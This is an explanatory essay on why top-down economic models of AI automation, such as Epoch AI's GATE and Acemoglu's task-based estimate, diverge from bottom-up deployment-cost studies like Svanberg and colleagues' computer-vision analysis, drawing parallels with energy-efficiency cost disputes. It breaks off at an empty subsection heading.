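# Top-down and bottom-up forecasts of AI automation: why they diverge and which predicts better

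## What top-down and bottom-up forecasts of automation measure

Forecasts of AI automation are estimates of when AI systems will do work that people are now paid to do, and how much of it. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published projections of what AI will add to yearly economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%. The projections differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology, partly because they use different methods, and partly because they may mean different events by "automation".

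In bank reconciliation, a bookkeeper compares a company's bank statement with its ledger, usually once a month, and explains every difference. Chatbots were little help with this because hardly any of the time goes into writing. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a browser or accounting software. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) gives reconciliation as an example of work that an agent with access to both the statement and the ledger completes from end to end. When will an agent take this task over from the bookkeeper?

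### Three dates for one task

A forecast of when a task will be automated can refer to at least three dates. The capability date is when an AI agent can do the task as well as a competent worker. The break-even date is when using an agent first costs less than using a person, all costs included. The displacement date is when employers need fewer people for the work. These dates can be far apart.

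Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño measure only technical capability, leaving out price, law and what employers choose to do. They had two language models rate all 18,796 task statements in O\*NET, the US catalogue of occupations, by how much of each task an agent available in October 2026 could do. After weighting the ratings by employment in 146 countries, they found that 35.2% of task time was at least partly delegable and 2.5% was fully delegable. For the 32.7% that was only partly delegable, a person still has to perform an essential step, or review and correct the work before anyone uses it. The ratings are judgments, not results from testing agents on the tasks, though a blind human rating of 300 tasks agreed closely with them.

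The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, running agents on the same tasks, and finding the task length at which the fitted success rate crosses 50%. A model with an eight-hour horizon has roughly even odds of completing a task that would take a person eight hours, though the model may not work for eight hours itself. Those odds are too low for work such as closing a ledger, and METR (2026) warns that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. Doubling the horizon does not halve the human work, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take longer to fix. The test tasks are also tidier than most jobs. According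 to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, they are self-contained, and a program can score them.

The break-even date depends on cost, which can mean running cost or deployment cost. Running cost is the cost of running the model on a task. Most of it is computing, which AI companies charge for by the token, a fragment of text. Deployment cost is the running cost plus the cost of integrating the agent with the firm's systems, checking its work, dealing with its failures and maintaining it.

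An invented example shows how far the cost ratio and the deployment cost can differ. Suppose reconciliation takes a bookkeeper two hours at $40 an hour, or $80, and the agent uses $3 worth of tokens. The cost ratio, meaning the agent's running cost divided by the cost of the person, is under 4%. The deployment cost also includes half an hour of someone's time to check the result ($20) and the bookkeeper's time to redo the one run in ten that fails ($8 on average). Connecting the agent to the bank and the ledger, and maintaining the connection, costs $6,000 over five years, or $100 for each of sixty monthly runs. The total is $131 per run, so the bookkeeper keeps the task. Even if tokens were free, the total would be $128.

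If an accounting firm spreads the same $6,000 over twenty clients, the connection costs $5 a run, the total drops to $36, and the agent is easily the cheaper option. The model, its price and its error rate are the same in both cases, so the break-even date applies to a task in a particular firm, not to a model. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) finds the same effect of scale in a cost study of computer vision.

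Job losses may or may not follow. The accounting firm might dismiss a bookkeeper, take on more clients with the same staff, or start selling weekly reconciliations. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure to AI, adoption, reassignment of tasks and change in employment as separate stages, and cites evidence that firms investing in AI can expand their sales and workforce.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, give some idea of how wide experts think this last gap is. They asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and forecasters with strong track records to assume that AI systems would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the experts expected US labor force participation to fall only from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attributed about half of that fall, some 10 million jobs, to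 AI. Participation is a blunt measure, because it does not change when a bookkeeper moves to other work, but the experts did not conclude that most jobs would disappear. They disagreed more about the economic effects of such systems than about how soon the systems would arrive.

### How forecasts run the dates together

Published forecasts seldom keep the three dates apart, often because their definitions blur them. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked when unaided machines would accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." The word "cheaply" brings in cost, but the instruction excludes most deployment costs, so the answers fall somewhere between a capability date and a break-even date.

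The researchers' combined forecast also differs greatly depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. It gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047, but the same chance for all occupations only by 2116, though the questions were worded almost identically. Grace and colleagues don't know what accounts for the gap, but suspect that framing explains at least part of it. A 69-year difference makes either date unreliable as a forecast of when any particular job will be automated.

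Other surveys set different cost limits. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A system that cost four times as much as a bookkeeper would fall within this limit, though no firm would buy it to save money. The median expert forecast for such a system, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050. Karger and colleagues counted a capability as achieved only if an AI system had it as cheaply and as reliably as people do. Any comparison of the two sets of forecasts has to account for this difference in cost limits.

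Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that AI would expose 300 million full-time jobs worldwide, but exposed jobs are not necessarily lost. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) reports the accompanying US estimate that AI would substitute for 7% of employment and complement 63%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, does forecast displacement. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) quotes his view that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Testing whether an AI agent can currently reconcile accounts would not confirm Amodei's forecast or refute the Goldman Sachs figure.

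### Three methods

A top-down model represents a whole economy or system and derives automation from a few totals and averages, such as investment, computing power, the stock of capital, and how readily one input can replace another. It projects economy-wide outcomes over time, such as growth, wages and the share of tasks that machines perform. Many top-down models are integrated assessment models, which combine technology, the economy and the feedbacks between them. Researchers first built these for climate and energy, and Epoch AI's GATE model applies the approach to AI. Such models leave out individual occupations, such as bookkeeping, partly by design. The IPCC's *Working Group III* volume on mitigation, part of the UN climate panel's third assessment, notes that statistical relationships among aggregates are generally more reliable than those among their parts, which is why modellers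 aggregate heavily when they look more than 10 or 15 years ahead.

A bottom-up estimate calculates the cost of deploying AI from the requirements and past costs of particular tasks and deployments. The inputs include minutes of labor, wages, tokens, error rates, checking time and the price of connecting software. The forecaster can then compare the deployment cost with the cost of a person. The $131 above is a toy example. Such a figure describes one moment, so forecasting a break-even date also requires an assumption about how each component will change.

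Trend extrapolation uses statistics to project a range of future costs from past costs, without modelling the parts or the whole. Some versions also use cumulative production, as in the experience curve, where unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Comparing the projected range with the cost of a person can give a break-even date, provided the data cover deployment cost and not just the price of tokens. The method does not predict what employers will do next.

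In practice forecasters mix these methods. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, point out that an engineering breakdown of a technology cannot by itself give the future cost of its components. The analyst has to estimate that cost from expert judgment or a learning curve, so the forecast inherits the weaknesses of whichever is used. Learning curves can mislead because whatever drove costs down in the past may not do so in the future. Surveys like those above record the judgment of people who may have used any of these methods, or none.

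### The labels in energy economics

The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" were in use before forecasters applied them to AI automation, and their meanings have varied. The IPCC used them as shorthand for aggregated and disaggregated models. A bottom-up model in energy economics is therefore usually an engineering model, which lists devices with the technical performance and cost of each. It need not draw on experience of installing the devices, and it can be as idealized as any model of the whole economy. AI forecasters have added further senses. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) asks for "bottom-up modelling of capabilities growth", which concerns what AI systems will be able to do, not what they cost to deploy.

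The long dispute over the cost of cutting emissions is a good reason not to assume that either approach is inherently more optimistic. *Paradigms of Energy Efficiency's Cost and Their Policy Implications* (Jaccard, 2011) traces the dispute to the oil crisis of the 1970s. Engineers compared two devices that provide the same service, such as two refrigerators, and weighed the extra purchase price of the efficient one against the energy it would save over its life. They then assumed that everyone switched, repeated the exercise for other services, and ranked the results by cost. A large block of the savings always had a cost below zero. Economists replied that if these savings were real, firms and households would already have taken them, so the engineers must have missed something.

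Jaccard illustrates what they missed with light bulbs. A compact fluorescent bulb can give the same light as an ordinary one and, on paper, is cheaper over its life. But people break bulbs, and the fluorescent one costs more to replace. Allowing for that risk might raise its effective price to 1.3 times the shelf price, against 1.1 times for the ordinary bulb. For years fluorescent bulbs also had an odd hue, warmed up slowly and did not work well with dimmers. Including such drawbacks can raise the estimated cost of cutting emissions. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that eliminating about 40% of US emissions by 2030 would cost less than $50 a tonne. In Jaccard's own model, which lists technologies explicitly but estimates behavior from the choices people make, the same cut required a price of $200.

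Kotchen, Rising and Wagner (2023), in *The Costs of 'Costless' Climate Mitigation*, compared the IPCC's technology-by-technology estimates with three leading top-down models. At costs below $50 a tonne, the IPCC's figures implied that the world could cut its 2030 emissions by 43%, while the models averaged 26%. Nearly all of the difference came from cuts that the IPCC counted as costing nothing or saving money, equal to 16% of emissions. Without those, the two approaches differed by less than 2 percentage points at costs between $20 and $50. The top-down modellers had assumed that no free savings existed, and the engineers had left out costs that do not appear on an invoice. Neither group had tested whether the savings were really free.

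Field evidence has contradicted both bottom-up and top-down cost estimates. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2015) reports a field test of a US home insulation program with more than 30,000 households. The bottom-up engineering projections of energy saved were about 2.5 times the actual savings, and the work cost about twice what it saved, a serious failure for the method, at least for home insulation. Yet Kotchen and colleagues note that broad environmental policies have often turned out cheaper than top-down analysts expected. They think bottom-up cost estimates often need revising upward and top-down ones downward, which seems right on this evidence.

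By its fourth assessment, the IPCC (2007) reported that total emissions cuts estimated by the two approaches largely overlapped, mostly because modellers had added bottom-up features to their top-down models. At carbon prices below $20 a tonne, both approaches gave possible cuts of roughly 9 to 18 billion tonnes a year in 2030. Estimates for individual sectors still differed. Bottom-up estimates were higher for buildings (1.9 to 2.3 billion tonnes, against 0.3 to 1.1 top-down) but lower for industry (0.5 to 1.3, against 1.2 to 3.2). The difference for industry may arise because the economy-wide models let buyers switch to different products.

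Top-down forecasts for AI are often higher than bottom-up ones, the reverse of the usual pattern in energy forecasts. The economist Anton Korinek's scenarios for the whole economy reach growth of 18% a year, according to AI Frontiers, while Daron Acemoglu, who builds up from the tasks that AI can profitably do, estimates a productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years. But AI forecasts share a puzzle with energy forecasts, in which people don't buy efficient light bulbs that appear to save them money. If a firm keeps paying a bookkeeper when an AI agent looks cheaper, either the firm is slow to see the saving or the estimate has left out a cost.

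Argument alone did not settle that question for light bulbs, and it is unlikely to settle it for agents. It can help to check which method has predicted best in the past, and for which of the three dates. Agents are too new to have much of a track record. Solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants have decades of forecasts that can be compared with actual costs, although that record is far more relevant to the break-even date than to displacement.

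## The case for modelling the whole economy

In the bookkeeping example, a firm that spread its software costs over twenty clients paid $36 for each reconciliation by an AI agent, against $80 for one by a bookkeeper. Both figures hold as long as few other firms switch to agents. If every accounting firm in the country switched and bookkeepers' wages fell from $40 an hour to $20, a reconciliation by hand would cost $40. One by an agent would cost $22, because the people who check and redo its work would also be cheaper. The saving per reconciliation would shrink from $44 to $18. Multiplying $44 by the number of reconciliations in the country would therefore overstate the national saving more than twofold, even though every input was correct for the firm it came from.

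Automation changes the price of computing as well as wages. A rush to deploy agents makes chips scarce and tokens more expensive. High chip prices then attract investment, and new factories and better designs make tokens cheaper a few years later. Some displaced bookkeepers take up work that agents cannot do, which raises output there, and part of the extra income goes back into chips. A bottom-up estimate takes wages and token prices as given, so it cannot show whether tokens would get cheaper faster if the world spent ten times as much on computing.

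Slow tasks also limit the gains from automating other tasks. A company that can close its ledger in minutes gains little if it still waits three weeks for the auditor. The value of automating one task therefore depends on how many others still need people, which no study of a single deployment can measure. Economists call this limit a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed that the parts of an economy that are hard to improve take up a growing share of its costs.

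The strongest reason to model the whole economy is that, over twenty years, economy-wide effects could matter more to a firm than anything in its own accounts, though they matter little when it is choosing software for next year.

### How GATE works

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) is an integrated assessment model of AI from the research group Epoch AI. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a feedback loop in which investment buys computing power and research makes that power more effective. Both allow AI to do more tasks, which raises output, and part of that output pays for more investment.

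The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on a computer. At the start of 2025, where the simulation begins, a dollar of hardware performs about 10^18 of them a year. Chip factories take years to build, so Epoch makes the cost of expansion rise steeply with its speed. It also assumes that 30% of the existing hardware wears out each year. Research then improves efficiency, and hardware and software follow the same rule:

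growth rate of efficiency = θ × E^(−φ) × R^λ

E is the efficiency reached so far and R is yearly research spending. The constant θ sets the starting pace of progress, which is 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software. With the default λ of 0.14, doubling research spending speeds up progress by only a tenth. The exponent φ makes improvements harder to find as efficiency rises, so each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by about 5% for hardware (φ = 0.077) and 20% for software (φ = 0.32). Progress also slows as either approaches an assumed ceiling.

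Effective compute puts the two together. It is the number of operations the hardware can perform multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so an algorithm that needs half as many operations doubles it. Each year it changes by

ΔC = C × (growth rate of S) − 0.3 × C + I × H × S

where C is effective compute, S is software efficiency, H is hardware efficiency and I is investment in new hardware, after subtracting what haste has wasted. Better software raises the value of every chip already running. Better hardware helps only through new chips.

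The next step, from computing power to automated tasks, matters most to the results and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch lines up all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest. At the start, AI can do 10% of them. It can do all of them once training compute, adjusted for better software, reaches 10^36.5 FLOP, some 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025. In between, the automated share f rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. With the default settings this works out at roughly

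f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C\* − 30.6) / 5.9

C\* is the size of the largest training run, multiplied by about 300 because a model can make up for some missing training by computing for longer on each task. The share of tasks automated stays at 10% until C\* reaches 10^30.6. After that, every tenfold increase automates another 15% of all tasks. Epoch uses the term "FLOP gap" for the 5.9 powers of ten between the first new automation and the last.

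The 10^36.5 figure comes from an earlier estimate of the computing needed to train a transformative AI system, based partly on the human brain and evolution. Epoch allows anything from 10^33 to 10^41. It concedes that the evidence for the FLOP gap is weak. One of its two sources for the initial 10% is a study of past automation by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, though Acemoglu's own forecast for AI is among the lowest.

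GATE uses the computing power left over from training to run "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount needed to match one person's output. By default, that amount ranges from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. The runtime computing available at the start, 10^28 FLOP a year, would support ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task, or 10,000 on the hardest if AI could do that task at all. The only deployment cost GATE includes is computing.

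People and digital workers together produce output:

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

W = (average of w^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

K is the capital stock, A is a constant, w is the amount of work done on a given task, and W combines the work on all tasks. Because ρ is negative, tasks complement each other, so a shortage of work on one limits what the others can contribute.

To see how strong that bottleneck is, suppose digital workers are so plentiful that the automated tasks no longer limit output. Raising the automated share from 10% to 30% then raises output by 51%, even with no new capital, provided that displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks, as they do in GATE by default. If they cannot move, output rises by 29%. So bottlenecks do limit what partial automation can achieve, but the limit is high, and the effect on annual growth depends on how quickly the economy gets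 there. A 51% gain adds about 2% a year to growth if it takes twenty years, and 23% a year if it takes two. In GATE, going from 10% to 30% takes a roughly twentyfold increase in effective compute.

Finally, Epoch computes the investment path that would be best for a typical household, as if a single "social planner" with perfect foresight divided the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research. The planner discounts benefits by 5% for each year they are delayed, never pays for the same training run twice, and knows from the start that full automation is possible.

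### What the simulations show

The announcement of Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) gives three main results. Investment in computing could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level at the time. Even with modest returns to research, the world could within two decades assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks. Economic growth during automation would be 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%, or roughly 6% to 60% a year.

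A few months later, two of the model's developers, Potlogea and Ho (2025), examined the results in more detail in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They report that world growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Passing 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, takes 50% to 70%. They had expected Baumol effects to slow growth more. In these results, "full automation" means AI can do every task, whether or not it actually does, so the model's timing is closer to a capability date than to a displacement date.

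These numbers are hard to believe, even for the model's developers. The default settings give world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They also put the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 at $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output, whereas Epoch estimates that the major AI firms spent around $200 billion in 2024. The investment figure is so high because workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year. If machines could eventually do all that work, reaching that point even slightly sooner would be worth an enormous investment.

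Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors did not make this investment because AI firms capture only part of the benefits, because investors fear regulation and special taxes, and because nobody knows what it will cost to automate physical work. They admit that they can't identify the main reason, and they treat the gap between the model's ideal and actual spending as some evidence that the world is investing too little. The gap is a larger version of the light-bulb puzzle. Since the model's ideal is around a hundred times what firms were spending, a cost missing from the model seems a better explanation than an oversight by every investor.

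Epoch added three optional frictions to the model to slow growth. The first, the "R&D wedge", reduces the return that investors expect from research, because rivals copy much of what is discovered. The second makes investors unsure how far automation can go. In Potlogea and Ho's version, investors gave even odds to full automation and to AI never automating more than 30% of tasks. The third stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks, which is about as pessimistic as an assumption about labor can be. With all three switched on, growth is still about 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in East Asian economies in the twentieth century, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

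In the formula for output, going from 10% to 40% automated raises output by 95% if workers can move and by 50% if the labor friction prevents them from moving. The other two frictions work through investment. The R&D wedge barely changes how much the planner invests in AI in 2025, but adding investor uncertainty lowers that investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

Rapid growth persists under all three frictions, which Potlogea and Ho take as a sign that the finding is robust. It is robust to those frictions, but none of them changes the assumption that enough computing power eventually automates everything. With the uncertainty option on, investors may doubt full automation, but Epoch still keeps it as the true outcome in every run. A growth rate "at 40% of tasks" also doesn't show when the economy will reach 40%, which is what a forecaster of break-even dates would most like to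 know.

In its guide to the model, Epoch AI describes the outputs as forecasts conditional on the chosen assumptions and says they are not its own predictions. It recommends the model for studying broad dynamics more than for producing numbers.

### What the reviewers objected to

In a referee report that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub recommended the paper for a good economics journal. He thought its treatment of technical progress would become a benchmark, especially the distinction between software progress, which improves every chip, and hardware progress, which improves only new ones. He also liked its attention to bottlenecks, which he found missing from much of what technology leaders say about AI.

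Golub's most important objection is that GATE uses a single fixed value for ρ, which sets how well tasks substitute for each other and so how far human work complements AI. He expects this relationship to change as AI improves. An AI that does routine work for an experienced professional makes the professional more valuable, but a better AI might supervise or replace them. He warned that many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changes or differs across the economy.

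The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin made a similar complaint about the model on their podcast, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Benzell said the model requires a single value for how easily any task can substitute for any other, including trimming a hedge for driving a bus, and that he had no idea how one would even begin to estimate it. Epoch's default value comes from a review of studies that measure something different, how well capital substitutes for labor across the US economy.

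Benzell and Fradkin also experimented with Epoch's website. Fradkin lowered the FLOP gap setting from 55% to 40% of the distance between current training runs and full automation, and the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. He found it suspicious that a parameter nobody knows anything about mattered so much. Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the site would accept and still got growth of 10% in 2030. He thought a model meant for exploring scenarios should include one in which AI does not take off.

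The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had nearly the opposite reaction. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he credited the model with explaining better than its predecessors how money from automation pays for more chip factories. But he thought it made fatal assumptions about what happens when AI systems become better researchers than people, or learn to build factories much faster, and that it in effect ignored superhuman performance. When he ran the website's 95th-percentile scenario, it was much slower than the course of events he considered most likely. He also could not tell which of the model's many parts affected the results.

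Potlogea and Ho infer from these opposing criticisms that confidence in either extreme is a mistake. That is reasonable, but criticism from both sides doesn't show that GATE's middle position is correct. Greenblatt objected to how GATE treats research by AI, and the economists objected mostly to how it treats tasks and investment, so all of them could be right.

Epoch itself lists many omissions from GATE. The model leaves out technical progress outside AI, which makes its growth figures too low. In the other direction, it lets software replace people at physical tasks without anyone building robots, and it ignores shortages of training data and laws that reserve jobs such as judging for people. The list of tasks is fixed, so nobody invents new jobs. Labor moves either instantly or not at all.

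GATE does not calculate wages, prices or interest rates. Its planner responds to scarcity, and Golub points out that under ideal markets, spillovers from research aside, the planner would make the same choices as a market. But the model cannot show what happens to a bookkeeper's wage when AI agents arrive, and price changes like that were a large part of the reason for modelling the whole economy. GATE does capture reinvestment and the way tasks hold each other back.

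### Acemoglu's multiplication

A top-down model can also predict very small gains from AI. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) starts from tasks, as a bottom-up forecast would, but it includes no actual deployments and derives a figure for the whole economy from a few averages. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. If AI works by making particular tasks cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average saving on them. If bookkeeping were 1% of all costs and AI made it 15% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.15%.

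The draft that Acemoglu circulated in April 2024 has four inputs. About 19.9% of US work, measured by its value, consists of tasks exposed to AI. Of these, 23% will be profitable to automate within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all work. AI saves 27% of the labor cost of such a task, the average from two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support. Labor is 57% of the total cost, so the overall saving is 15.4%. Then

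0.046 × 0.154 = 0.0071

or a productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years. That is about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then reduced the figure to 0.55%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and later ones will be harder.

The 23% comes from a bottom-up study of what it costs to deploy computer vision, which Acemoglu applied to AI of every kind. Changing it while keeping the other inputs fixed has a large effect:

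| Exposed tasks that are profitable to automate | Share of all work automated | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 23% (Acemoglu) | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 15.9% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 19.9% | 3.1% |

An error in one cost study causes an equal percentage error in the forecast for the entire US economy. Even the bottom row gives only 0.3% a year, so getting anywhere near GATE's forecast requires changing other inputs too.

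The cost saving is one candidate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found typical productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled studies and 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces. Acemoglu's figure of 27% is within both ranges. The ten-year gain would be 0.4% with a cost saving of 15%, and 1.6% with a saving of 60%.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same formula but arrives at economy-wide productivity growth of about 20%. It projects that models will keep improving, so that AI makes people 175% more productive at affected tasks on average over the decade. That larger boost explains only part of the 20%, because with Acemoglu's other inputs it would give 4.6%. The 4.6% also treats 175% as the saving, but a worker who is 175% more productive needs 36% of the former time, a saving of 64%. Using 64% instead gives 1.7%.

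The exposed share has probably risen too. Acemoglu's figure of 19.9% draws on ratings from 2023, before agents could do much. Replacing it with Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's 35.2% of task time would raise the gain to 1.2%, though the two are only loosely comparable because the second is not a US figure and uses a different notion of exposure. According to a later revision of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu said in an October 2026 interview that agents had arrived faster than he expected, though he still thought firms were slow to adopt them.

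Acemoglu's formula omits the feedback in which firms reinvest their savings in chips and the chips expose more tasks to AI. This omission makes his estimate easy to check, but too low if AI keeps improving quickly. It also makes the estimate a good baseline for testing how much the feedback matters.

### Where the two models part

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) surveys estimates of AI's effect on productivity and attributes their wide range to differences in method and time horizon. One can check how much of the disagreement between GATE and Acemoglu remains once their inputs match.

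Suppose the automated share in GATE rose over ten years by the same 4.6% of all work that Acemoglu expects, from 10% to 14.6%. GATE's formula for output would then give a total gain of about 9%, or 5% if workers could not move, both of which are less than 1% a year. Changing only how many tasks AI takes over in a decade therefore removes most of the explosive growth.

The 9% is still more than ten times Acemoglu's 0.71%. About half of this remaining gap, in proportional terms, comes from the cost saving. Acemoglu assumes AI cuts labor costs by 27%, while in GATE digital workers soon become so plentiful that labor for an automated task costs almost nothing. If Acemoglu's saving were 100%, his result would be 2.6%. The rest of the gap comes from a difference in method. Hulten's theorem holds exactly only for small changes, and in GATE digital workers also do far more of each task than people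 did before.

Other growth models fit this pattern. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which tasks are poor substitutes for each other, as in GATE. AI can automate both production and research in their model, but the slow improvement of human labor still holds back growth. The paper also describes a model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. In both models, whether the bottleneck prevents explosive growth depends largely on the speed of automation.

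The top-down models disagree mainly about how many tasks AI will take over in a given period and how much cheaper it will make them. Feedback from investment matters because it can raise both the number of tasks and the savings, but its strength depends on the assumed link between computing power and automated tasks, for which Epoch has little evidence. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) similarly criticises economy-wide estimates for depending on how the gains vary across tasks and firms, which economists have rarely estimated directly. Totals for the whole economy can't supply those numbers, so Acemoglu had to take his 23% from people who had worked out the cost of automating particular tasks.

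## The case for counting the costs of each deployment

Automating 4.6% of an economy would take many separate decisions, as bakeries, hospitals and accounting firms each choose whether to buy a particular system for a particular task. Much of what they pay to build the system, or to adapt and maintain it, is a fixed cost that stays the same however much work the system does. A large user may therefore adopt a system that a small one turns down, as in the bookkeeping example. A forecast that uses only economy-wide averages can predict that a task will be automated away even when most of the firms that pay people to do it have no reason to automate it.

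Earlier software spread unevenly in the same way. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* cites research showing that 250 firms accounted for 85% of US private spending on software developed in-house between 2009 and 2018. On a Goldman Sachs podcast in mid-2026, the MIT researcher Neil Thompson said that computers looked able to take over many routine tasks in the 1980s, but that firms have automated only a fraction of them.

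### What it costs to automate one task

Acemoglu took the 23% from *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), by Svanberg, Li and colleagues in Thompson's group. The paper estimated how much of the work that computer vision could do would also be worth automating. Computer vision is software that interprets images, for example to spot defects on a production line. The estimates are based on the cost of custom systems, each trained for a single task, and they predate general-purpose agents. The percentages therefore don't describe what firms can buy today, but the method still applies.

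Svanberg and colleagues searched O\*NET for tasks that computer vision could take over and found 414 in US businesses outside farming, such as checking that a tray holds all the required items. For each task, an average of nine people who knew the job told them the highest error rate a qualified worker could have. They counted a system as a replacement only if it met that standard, since a firm would not keep a worker who fell below it.

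Accuracy is expensive because it requires training images that someone has to collect and label. In the study's formula, halving the permitted error rate multiplies the number of images needed by about 300. A respondent who gave the acceptable error rate as 4% when it was really 8% would therefore greatly overstate the data cost for that task, and the researchers admit that many respondents may have had only a vague idea of the acceptable rate. The formula is also based on systems that were at most 95% accurate, but about 40% of the tasks require higher accuracy.

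The total cost of a system over an assumed life of five years is

cost = building + data + training + five years of (maintenance + new data + retraining + running)

with future costs discounted at 5% a year and computing getting 22% cheaper every year. If the total is less than the firm would pay people to do the same task over the same five years, the firm adopts the system. Otherwise it keeps the workers.

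The study's example is a small bakery. Bakers look over their ingredients to see whether anything has spoiled, and a camera with trained software could do that instead. Checking quality makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so with five bakers earning $48,000 each, the work costs

5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400

a year, or about $65,000 over five years after discounting. Engineers would charge $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. That comes to $2.87 million over the same period, before the bakery has paid for a single training image.

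Svanberg and colleagues allow 40 cents of computing for each hour of human work replaced, which they consider an overestimate. For the bakery, this comes to $240 a year, less than 2% of the cost of the labor the system would replace. But the bakery should still leave the job to its bakers, because it would need about 220 of them before the savings covered the engineering alone. An industrial bakery might reach the "minimum viable scale", the size at which the system and the workers cost the same.

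The engineering costs are the weakest input. They come from one IBM project, in which ten engineers spent six months building a system to forecast demand. The study applies these costs to every task, even though the project did not involve images. A system for checking flour might well need fewer engineers.

### From one bakery to every US firm

When Svanberg and colleagues repeated the comparison for all the tasks and for firms of every size, they found that the tasks worth automating made up only 23% of the pay for vision tasks. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of US pay, so those worth automating account for 0.4%. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

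The researchers then varied their assumptions:

| Assumption | Share of vision-task pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm pays for its own system | 23% |
| The system is worth twice as much as the worker it replaces | 30% |
| Engineering costs 80% lower, or data costs halved, or less accuracy required | 33% at most |
| A "bare-bones" system, with a small engineering team and free data and computing | 49% |
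| One system for each task, shared by the whole US economy | 88% |

The 23% estimate is not very sensitive to the engineering costs behind it, since cutting them by four-fifths adds at most ten percentage points. The cost of data seems to matter as much as the cost of engineers. With that cut, engineering would cost about $570,000 over five years, less than the $720,000 for the bare-bones system, yet the bare-bones system is worth buying for far more of the work. Most of the difference must come from the training data, which the bare-bones case treats as free.

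Adoption rises slowly as systems get cheaper because the savings from automation vary so much between tasks. A system costing $1,000 would be too expensive for some tasks in small firms, while a few tasks would justify a system costing more than $100 million. Each step in adoption therefore requires costs to fall by another large percentage. If the whole cost of a system fell by 50% a year from 2022, half of the vision work would be worth automating by 2026. If it fell by 10% a year, less than half would be worth automating by 2042.

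The study can't determine which of these rates is right. It includes a measured trend for the price of computing, but computing is a small part of the total cost, and as it gets cheaper, how fast the total falls depends increasingly on the other costs. The 23% is an estimate from actual prices and wages, whereas the dates depend on the assumed rate of decline.

Sharing a system among firms makes far more automation worthwhile than any plausible cut in cost would. But Svanberg and colleagues expected sharing to spread slowly, because a system that finds broken bones in x-rays may not find cancer in ultrasounds, firms may refuse to hand over their images, and sellers have to win each customer. In their simulation, significant automation would arrive within a decade if platforms grew by 20% a year, but would take several decades if they grew by 5%.

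The researchers also tested their measure against data from 2010 to 2020. Together with the share of vision tasks in each occupation, it explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk across US occupations, states and months. Most older measures of exposure to automation explained less than 3%, but the best explained 10.7%. This is at most weak evidence for the method. Few firms used computer vision for much of that decade, so the measure may be picking up other differences between occupations.

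### Why a firm might automate only part of a task

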